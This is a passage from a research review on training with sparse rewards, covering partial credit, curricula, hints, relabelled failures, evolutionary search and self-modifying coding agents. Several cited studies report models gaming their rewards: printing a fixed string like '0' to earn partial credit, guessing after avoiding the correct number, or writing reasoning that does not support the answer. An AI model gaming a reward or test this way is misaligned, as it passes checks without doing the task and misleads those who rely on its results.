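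| The program is correct | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

The reward for a correct program depends mainly on how much of the gap it closes between a slow baseline and an expert's version. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a program that takes 4 closes three quarters of the gap and earns 0.75, plus 0.16 for beating the baseline, for a total of 0.91.

Partial credit can stop reinforcing failed programs once good programs appear. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, four don't compile, two crash and two give wrong results. The two with wrong results have the highest scores, so each gets an advantage of +1.5. If a correct program that earns 0.91 replaces one of the crashing programs, the group's average rises above the 0.10 that wrong results earn, and the programs with wrong results get a small penalty. If the correct program is slow and earns only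 0.15, the update still reinforces the wrong results.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with several versions of the reward and tested it on 306 new tasks.

| Training reward | Correct programs | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| Full reward without the failure ladder | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Full reward without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% | 31.1% |
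| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |

Removing the ladder lowered the share of correct programs by 15 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that the ladder helped. Removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, which applies only to already correct programs, lowered the share by nearly as much. With the simple correctness reward and no ladder, 50 percent of programs were correct. The researchers trained each version with only one random seed and say the comparison can't establish that any component is necessary.

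A similar reward backfired in *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), a study of less common programming languages. A program earned 1 if it was correct and 0.2 if it ran without errors but produced a wrong result. The model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". Two models trained this way solved 13.3 and 15.6 percent of held-out problems from the same source, compared with 24.8 percent for a model trained without partial credit. On a second set of problems, the difference was small enough to be ordinary variation between runs.

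A program that prints "0" compiles and runs, as every correct program must, but it has little else in common with a solution. It is also far easier to write, so it is the kind of mediocre output that can crowd out better ones.

### Rewards that made the model worse

Poorly chosen intermediate rewards can do more than slow learning down. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions for grade-school mathematics. They added each to the same three basic rewards for format and correct answers, then trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 500 steps. The basic rewards alone gave an accuracy of 43.8 percent. Three of the additions were disastrous:

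| Added reward | What the model learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | To write almost no reasoning and give an arbitrary number | 3.0% |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, +1 otherwise | To avoid the correct number while reasoning, then guess | 5.5% |
| 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | To cut its reasoning short | 9.4% |

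Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation fits the second and third rewards, but the first gave its bonus only for correct answers. Training with the first reward may have favored the shortest correct solutions until the model wrote too little to solve most problems.

Other graded rewards worked well. The best one gave up to 3 points for reasoning on at least three separate lines and raised accuracy to 64.9 percent. A model could easily exploit this reward by adding filler lines, but the model's correct solutions contained more lines and more arithmetic than its incorrect ones. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best rewards and reported their accuracy using the same test problems.

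### When partial credit is worth giving

The case for partial credit is strongest when the policy almost never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model trained on synthetic programming tasks, first with credit for each test passed and then, after 100 steps, with a reward only for passing all of them. It learned faster and more steadily than a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward from the start. When Li and colleagues made a similar switch after 256 of 768 steps, the result was about the same as with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Their models may already have succeeded often enough to make the initial partial credit unnecessary.

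A model can learn without partial credit even if it rarely succeeds at first. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that a model could begin learning from an all-or-nothing reward with a starting success rate of 0.09 percent. With 128 attempts per training step, that is about one success every nine steps. A trainer who can run more attempts may therefore not need partial credit.

If successes are too rare even for that, the near misses that earn credit should have the features that make real solutions work. On problems with a known solution, the trainer can check this as Li and colleagues did, by measuring whether an update based on partial credit makes the solution more probable. The trainer should also reward full success throughout training, and stop giving partial credit once successes appear regularly.

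If the policy already succeeds occasionally but produces near misses far more often, an all-or-nothing reward is usually the better first choice. The trainer may need to repeat the run, though, because the policy can by chance succeed too rarely to learn anything.

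## Are easier tasks, hints and relabelled failures better than partial credit?

A trainer can keep an all-or-nothing reward and still give the policy more successes to learn from by changing the task. The policy might practice an easier version, see part of the answer, or get credit for reaching a goal other than the intended one. It still has to succeed at something, so it can't earn the reward with a near miss. These methods have often worked better than simple partial credit, but most require the trainer to know part of the solution or to have easier tasks that teach the right skills.

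### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

A *curriculum* is an ordering of training tasks, usually from easier to harder. The standard reference is a 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues. According to *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019), the 2009 paper showed that a curriculum helps even when a model learns from examples with known answers, such as in classifying shapes. A curriculum has a further use in reinforcement learning, where a task that is too hard gives no signal.

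Suppose the policy succeeds at a task with probability p, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is p, so a success beats the average by 1 − p and a failure falls short of it by p. The average squared difference, or variance, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variance equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², where p is the policy's success rate, so it is largest when p is one half. It is 0.25 there, 0.09 at a success rate of 10 or 90 percent, and 0 if the policy always fails or always succeeds.

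The group-relative update divides by the standard deviation, so the important quantity is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. This chance also peaks at a success rate of one half, but the peak is much flatter. For a group of eight, the chance is 99 percent at one half and still 83 percent at one fifth.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to pick the most useful questions automatically. These questions change as the policy improves, so *Frontier Learning* uses programs that keep generating new ones during training.

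A task of medium difficulty isn't always worth practicing. A policy that guesses coin flips succeeds half the time but never improves. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) instead chose the tasks on which the learner was improving fastest, as well as those on which it was getting worse, to keep it from forgetting them. Their learner solved a Minecraft maze that it could not solve when trained on that maze alone.

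### Starting near the goal

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) makes a task easier by starting the policy close to the goal. In one simulation, a robot arm has to slide a ring to the bottom of a peg. The trainer starts with the ring already there, moves the arm at random for a short time, and uses the positions it passes through as starting points. After the policy has practiced from these, the trainer keeps the ones from which it succeeds 10 to 90 percent of the time, then moves the arm at random from those to find slightly more distant starting points.

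The trainer needs one example of the finished state and a way to place the robot in any position. Random moves from the goal must also be able to reach the original starting points, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as cracking an egg.

When the policy practiced from all starting positions at once, it succeeded about 10 percent of the time on the ring task and 2 percent on a second task, turning a key in a lock. It succeeded only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, it also learned to succeed from many distant positions.

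Partial credit for closeness works badly on the ring task. If the reward depends on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg instead of lifting it over the top. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance reward to their curriculum, it made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task.

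### Counting a miss as a hit

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching a different goal. Its example is a hockey puck that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Their simplest test uses a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The policy sees the current row and a target row, flips one bit per step, and gets a reward of −1 for every step until the two match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a policy that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never reach the target.

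Suppose the task is to turn a row of four bits from 0000 into 1111, and an attempt ends at 0110. The trainer stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach 1111 and once as a success at reaching 0110. Many relabelled attempts with different targets can teach the policy to flip the bits that differ from the target, which also works for 1111. A standard learning algorithm solved this task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but up to 50 with it. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) found a similar effect with another type of algorithm, where only the version with relabelling did better than chance at 16 bits.

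Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The arm nearly mastered all three tasks with relabelling but solved none without it. Relabelling worked best when the new goal was a position that the object reached later in the same attempt.

They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with several rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy pushes in the wrong direction lost points. They tested only simple distance formulas, and they note that others had succeeded at similar tasks with more elaborate rewards.

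Relabelling requires a policy that takes the goal as an input and a task in which every result counts as reaching some goal. The goals also have to be worth practicing. If a robot arm never touches the box it is meant to move, the relabelled attempt only teaches it to leave the box where it is. Language models often lack suitable goals, since a wrong answer to one mathematics problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth solving. Proofs are an exception, because a trainer can extract smaller proofs from a failed one.

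### Showing part of the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model answer questions with written reasoning and trained it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model as if it had produced the reasoning unaided. They repeated this cycle with the improved model.

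On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model reached 68.8 percent accuracy without these hints and 72.5 percent with them. On GSM8K, the hints added only 0.6 percentage points and produced usable reasoning for 0.5 percent of the training problems. They helped most with addition. After one round of training with hints, accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from less than 1 percent to 32 percent. Without hints, the model had to get good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next length.

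A model given the answer as a hint can write a justification that doesn't support it. Even after training, Zelikman and colleagues' model sometimes wrote only that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it. Checking the final answer doesn't detect this, and with five options, random guessing is right about 20 percent of the time. The team also tried replacing the hints with more varied sampling, but this produced even more right answers with wrong reasoning and led to worse models.

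More recent methods, such as the one by Qu and colleagues, start the policy from the opening of a known solution instead. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that such openings raised the success rate on hard MATH problems from 9.1 percent without help to 79.0 percent with the longest opening. The policy eventually has to solve problems without these hints, so some trainers shorten them during training. QuestA, for example, can show half of the solution at first and a quarter later.

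### Turning a solution into an exam question

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, object that a policy given the key intermediate results never has to discover them. Their method, SCRL, uses a language model to turn a known solution into four problems of increasing difficulty, ending with the original. The policy answers all four in order in one attempt, and a program checks each answer.

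A correct answer counts only if the answers to all earlier parts are also correct. The group-relative formula then compares the attempts on each part separately, and the advantage for a part applies only to the text that answers it. The table shows a hypothetical group of four attempts.

| Parts solved | Parts credited | Advantage, part 1 | Advantage, part 2 | Advantage, parts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
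| 1, 2 and 4 | 1 and 2 | +0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | +0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| None | None | −1.73 | −1 | 0 |

Without the unbroken-run rule, the first attempt would get +1.73 for its answer to part 4. The rule stops the policy from earning credit for a lucky guess, but it also withholds credit when the policy finds a valid way around part 3. For each problem, half of the attempts use the original wording with an ordinary outcome reward, so the policy also trains without the extra parts.

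Compared with outcome reward alone, SCRL raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 30.9 to 35.0 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 36.4 to 38.3 percent for one with 14 billion. QuestA reached 32.0 and 36.8 percent. Jiang and colleagues also tested variations of the method on the smaller model, using five of the benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
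|---|---|
| Original problems only | 40.3% |
| Four times as many hard problems | 41.2% |
| The four parts as separate problems | 41.7% |
| The four parts together, credit for every correct part | 41.9% |
| The four parts together, credit for the last answer only | 43.9% |
| The four parts together, credit for an unbroken run | 44.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from having the policy work through the parts in order. Rewarding only the last answer worked almost as well as the full method, and rewarding every correct part was clearly worse. The subproblems therefore seem to have helped mainly by making success at the original problem more likely, rather than through credit for intermediate answers.

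### Letting a model write the easier problems

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, dispense with the known solution, though they still need the final answers. They collected mathematics problems that a model with 3 billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. Their method, SOAR, uses two copies of this model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes a set of 64 questions with answers, and the student trains on them for 10 steps and then tries a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is

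student's accuracy after training − student's accuracy before training

The student then returns to its earlier state, and the teacher tries another set of questions. Once its questions help enough on average, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

A teacher rewarded for its student's learning could give away answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutoring models, finds that whether such a reward favors teaching over giving answers depends on how the trainer measures learning. SOAR's teacher never sees the hard problems, so it can't pass on their answers.

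After direct training on the hard problems, the student solved 9.6 percent of held-out hard problems from MATH at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's best questions raised this by 9.3 percentage points, while making four times as many attempts in direct training raised it by only 2.8. The student still failed most of these problems. It could also occasionally have solved some of them at the start, since a problem with a success rate of 0.5 percent will go unsolved in 128 attempts about half the time.

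Sundaram and colleagues compared this teacher with three others rewarded for writing questions of middling difficulty. One of the three had students who made little or no progress. The questions were also much less varied, scoring about 11 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains, compared with 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for the student's improvement.

Only a third of SOAR's most useful questions came with a fully correct solution, compared with 55 percent of the questions from the middling-difficulty teachers. The researchers conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers when a model is stuck. But a student rewarded for matching wrong answers could still pick up bad reasoning, which a test of final answers may not reveal. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every reward for the teacher requires training several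 students.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, applies a similar idea to a single target problem. It generates many variants of the problem, trains on the ones it proves or disproves, and keeps retrying the original. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to know the answers in advance.

*A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) uses easier tasks to train a program on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Training on a hard unsolved puzzle gave no positive signal, so the program practiced on simpler subcases of it. Its successes and failures determined which subcases it tried next.

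### Learning from a second try

A failed attempt can serve as a hint. In *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a program checks the policy's first answer. If the answer is wrong, the trainer then shows the policy its failed attempt with an instruction to reflect on it and try something else. The trainer pools the scores of all first attempts and retries. If four first attempts fail and one of the four retries succeeds, only that retry gets a positive advantage, and the seven failures get the same negative advantage.

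The first attempt gets no reward, even though it may have helped the policy find the answer. The policy therefore continues from the failure without learning to repeat it, which keeps the two meanings of promise separate. The policy did worse when Dao and colleagues instead gave the whole sequence credit for the final success.

The researchers tested the trained models on first attempts only. Across seven benchmarks, the model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 22.0 percent accuracy, compared with 21.1 percent after ordinary outcome training, and the model with 4 billion averaged 31.0 percent, compared with 28.8 percent. On a smaller model, training with retries reached the same peak accuracy as doubling the number of independent attempts, with 39 percent fewer generated tokens. The model still gets no training signal when every retry also fails.

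### Choosing between these methods and partial credit

| Method | What earns the reward | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting near the goal | Reaching the real goal from a closer start | A finished state and the ability to start anywhere |
| Relabelling | Reaching the place where the attempt ended up | Many possible goals that require similar skills |
| Answer or opening as a hint | A right answer with help | A known answer or solution |
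| Subproblems | An unbroken run of right answers | A known solution with results a program can check |
| Teacher and student | For the teacher, the student's improvement | Hard problems with known answers, and much more computation |
| Retries | A right answer on any try | Retries that sometimes succeed |
| Partial credit | A result that scores as close to success | A good measure of closeness |

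Partial credit requires the least knowledge of the solution, but it can teach a model to produce near misses instead of real successes. Easier tasks, hints or relabelled failures are usually worth trying first if the trainer can meet their requirements.

Easier tasks have a similar weakness, because they can reward a method that fails on the real task. A policy that learns addition from sums without carrying, such as 23 + 14, can get every answer right by adding each column separately, but this method gives the wrong answer to 27 + 15. The all-or-nothing reward doesn't discourage the method until training includes sums with carrying. Zelikman and colleagues had a related problem when they trained for longer in the first round without hints, and the model became too specialized in one-digit sums.

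Policies can also learn bad habits from their starting positions. In a maze experiment by Florensa and colleagues, some policies happened to succeed first from one side of the goal and then learned to move in the same direction from everywhere. A reverse curriculum makes this less likely by spreading the starting points more evenly around the goal. But Chiu, Lee and colleagues warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* (2021) that these starting points can also be biased, causing the policy to overfit to them or the curriculum to expand slowly.

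Mixing the real task into training from the beginning would expose such habits early. But when Qu and colleagues trained on easy and hard problems together, the policy improved faster on the easy ones and often stalled or got worse on the hard ones. Sundaram and colleagues tested both mixing the two and training on the easier questions first. They chose mixing for one set of hard problems and easier questions first for another, so the best order apparently depends on the problems.

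If nobody has proved a theorem, the trainer cannot divide its proof into parts or give the first steps as a hint. The policy can still retry, practice on variants, and collect proofs of smaller statements from its failures. The trainer cannot easily measure whether this practice helps with the theorem, because the success rate stays at 0 until the first proof. SOAR has the same limit, because its teacher gets no reward for questions that bring the student closer to a first success until that success comes. Until then, the trainer has to predict which variants and failures are worth pursuing.

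## What does evolutionary search gain from keeping weak variants?

Evolutionary search repeatedly varies stored candidates and selects among them. It can keep several failed candidates, build on each and test the results, so it doesn't have to rely on a single prediction of which will lead to a better one. A *stepping stone* is a variant that has little value in itself but later leads to a better one.

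### Programs that evolved a hard function

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues looked for stepping stones in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a software world where small programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It requires at least five uses of Avida's only logic instruction, coordinated with many other instructions.

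Each of the two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU by 32. A program could earn each reward only once in its lifetime, so it couldn't collect more by repeating an easy function, as the bicycle program did by riding in circles. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
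|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, although they tried more programs on average (21.5 million versus 12.2 million). The middle row covers 36 environments with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was necessary. Across these environments, 34 percent of populations evolved EQU, compared with 46 percent when all functions earned rewards, a difference that could be due to chance.

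The simpler functions helped because they supplied parts of EQU. In one population that the researchers traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. These functions were complete successes at smaller tasks, so they are more like the easier tasks in a curriculum than like near misses. Lenski and colleagues expect some readers to object that they biased the experiment by choosing a function that evolution could build from simpler useful ones, and they reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this.

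The large reward for EQU also mattered. Of the 23 mutations that completed EQU, 20 broke at least one simpler function that the parent could perform. Without a reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 would have been harmful overall.

The experiment also produced useful intermediate programs that no one could have identified from a score. In the traced population, 111 mutational steps separated the original program from the first one to perform EQU. Of these, 45 improved the program's ability to reproduce, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut reproduction by more than half. Only two programs had the resulting genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The step before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of those,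 EQU depended on it.

A search that discarded every variant worse than its parent would have lost those three lines, though it might have reached EQU by another route. The harmful mutants in Avida survived by chance, copying themselves before a neighbor's offspring overwrote them. The experiment never compared keeping weak variants with discarding them, so it is much stronger evidence for rewarding simpler functions than for saving every failure.

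### Rewarding difference instead of closeness

If scores can hide stepping stones, a search might do better by ignoring the scores. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a score deceptive if it steers the search the wrong way. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when the fingers pull apart and loosens only when they push together.

They tested the idea in simulated mazes, where small neural networks steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One search favored robots that finished close to the goal in a straight line. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so robots stuck there scored well. The alternative, *novelty search*, scored each robot by how much its final position differed from others:

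novelty = average difference from the k most similar results so far

The program compares each robot's result with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there scores close to 0. A robot that finishes in an empty corridor scores highly even if it is further from the goal, and the search builds on it. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

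| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing robots at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, which walked 4.04 meters on average with controllers from novelty search and 2.88 meters with controllers from a search that rewarded distance. A reward for distance can favor a robot that falls a long way forward over one that makes a clumsy first attempt at stepping.

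Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to predict which intermediate results, or stepping stones, lead to it. Stanley has illustrated this with a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The ancestors of a picture of a skull didn't look like skulls, and a search that rewarded resemblance to the skull failed to recreate it. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) makes the more cautious claim that stepping stones often fail to improve the score and may even lower it.

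One objection is that the researchers designed the dead ends to make straight-line distance a misleading measure of progress. Someone with a map could reward a shorter walking distance to the goal instead, and the dead ends would no longer mislead the search. But the maze is meant to represent problems where nobody has a map. Its lesson applies less to problems with a good measure of progress, such as the one the Avida populations faced. The simpler functions there supplied parts of EQU, whereas reaching the wrong side of a wall supplies no part of a route around it.

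Novelty search also needs a limited range of things to try. After the researchers removed two outer walls, robots could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering into empty space, and the search nearly always failed. A language model that writes programs can similarly produce endless different programs that don't work.

Novelty search also depends on the definition of difference. It still worked in the hard maze when it recorded only which quarter of the maze a robot finished in. But when it recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could be the same distance from it. The trainer therefore has to know which differences matter, even without knowing which result is better.

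Other researchers obtained similar results in mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search solved the hard maze in 93 of 100 runs. In the most deceptive maze, it succeeded in 48 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal never did. Surprise search, which rewards results that differ from what recent trends predict, succeeded in 67. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then refining that solution with the objective.

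### Archives that keep different kinds of variants

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, selects for both difference and quality. The trainer chooses a few features, such as weight and number of legs for walking robots, and divides the possible combinations into a grid. Each cell stores the best robot found so far with those features. The program picks a stored robot, changes it, and places the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse robot. A slow six-legged robot can therefore stay in the grid even if every four-legged robot is faster, and one of its descendants might have four legs and be faster than all of them.

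Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019 for video games with very sparse rewards. It stores situations instead of designs. The program records how to reach each new kind of situation, returns to one of them and explores from there. An ordinary learner may have to find a long route again before it can try anything new at the end. In the earlier building example, Go-Explore would return directly to the spot two steps from the exit. The method needs a way to return to earlier situations, such as a saved state of the game.

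Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies evolutionary search to computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes how language models propose changes to stored programs, a scoring function tests the results, and the best ones are used in later rounds. The language models don't change. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve's store of programs draws on *island* models, in which several populations evolve mostly separately so that one early leader doesn't dominate. The paper also describes CodeEvolve, an open-source system that adds a MAP-Elites archive and reportedly matches or beats AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. The system in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) keeps every program that runs, whatever its score.

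### How much does the archive help?

These systems have many parts, and their successes don't show which parts matter. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and picks the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random sample of the programs that ran, regardless of score, and asks for a new batch.

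With $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the batch method on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so individual wins and losses may be due to chance. In a separate test on ten optimization problems, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues add that a later study of open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars, also found a very simple method competitive with AlphaEvolve.

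Reformulating the problem could matter far more than changing the search. For one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the previous result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

Independent sampling uses no stepping stones, so its results suggest that a capable model can often write a good program without them. The batch method does build on earlier programs and had the better average rank of the two, so the evidence against elaborate rules for choosing among stored programs is stronger than the evidence against storing them. Stepping stones may matter more when a solution has to develop over many rounds. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres touching a central one, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve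 reached 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this comparison doesn't show how much its archive helped.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

A program in an archive can also be an AI agent that edits programs, including itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead of requiring a proof.

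In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive. A language model examines a task the agent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the agent then adds to its own code. The new agent takes a set of programming tests and enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

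The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that the search has not yet built on much. An agent that scores 50 percent and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that scores only 20 percent gets almost the same weight, 0.047.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. The original agent solved 20 percent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents. The researchers also tried three changes to the method and tested all versions on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

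| Method | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always build on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Let the original agent make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is weak evidence for keeping bad variants, because that method also throws away good ones. The second row is a better test, because that method keeps the archive but never builds on a weaker agent. It scored about 10 percentage points lower than the full method on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full method's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as either method in the last two rows.

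### Measuring promise by descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets weak agents produce successors, but it is still based on the assumption that a higher score means more promise. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) question this assumption because an agent may solve many tasks but produce poor successors, while a weaker agent may have a design that is easier to improve.

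They call an agent together with all its descendants a *clade*, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its clade. This is promise in the sense of what continuing from a variant will achieve. The true value is unknown during the search, so the program estimates it from all the tests that members of the clade have taken:

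estimated promise = tests passed in the clade ÷ tests taken in the clade

Two hypothetical agents show how this can reverse a ranking:

| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Estimated promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 passed | 15 of 40 passed | 27 ÷ 60 = 0.45 |
| B | 8 of 20 passed | 28 of 40 passed | 36 ÷ 60 = 0.60 |

A search that used only each agent's own score would build on A, but B has the higher estimate. For each agent, the program draws a random success rate from the range that fits the clade's record, then builds on the agent with the highest draw. If a clade has few test results, the range is wide, so a new agent sometimes gets the highest draw without having the highest estimate.

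Further tests go mainly to agents that have done well, so good descendants count for more in the clade's total. This moves the estimate closer to the best agent's performance than a plain average would be. The search also limits how fast it creates agents, so after 800 tests, for example, it would have about 55.

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every change uses the same amount. It doesn't show that the estimate of clade metaproductivity is accurate.

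The researchers checked the estimate by measuring its correlation with the best score later reached among an agent's descendants. They left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate would not include part of the result it was meant to predict. They compared it with the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that builds on the best agent so far. The weighted figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests.

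| Measure of promise | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The estimate from descendants did best in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. Each system's correlations also seem to come from its own set of agents, so the three measures may not have been tested on the same prediction problem.

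All three systems then started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the success rate from 40 to 56.7 percent, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50 percent for SICA, which broke down before using its whole budget. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks. On Polyglot, the three systems reached 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent, in the same order. Gideoni and colleagues found in their own tests of agent design that an agent can look best largely by luck when evaluations are small and noisy, so these comparisons need to be repeated.

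The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench. Part of this saving comes from running changes and tests in parallel, not from how the system measures promise. A larger run raised the success rate on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On tasks the search had not used, from another version of the benchmark, the rate rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent, so the agent had learned more than how to pass the tests used in the search.

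An agent's descendants show how promising it is only after the search has spent compute creating and testing them. A new agent has no descendants, so its first estimate rests on its own results. The method spreads its early attempts across different agents and revises its estimates as descendants are tested. A judge who has to forecast an agent's future doesn't have those later results to correct the forecast.

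### Learning from the failures in the archive

An agent can also use stored failures to decide what to change in its code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing agents but gives each agent more evidence when it edits its code. Earlier systems gave the agent one failed attempt. The new method can also give it attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

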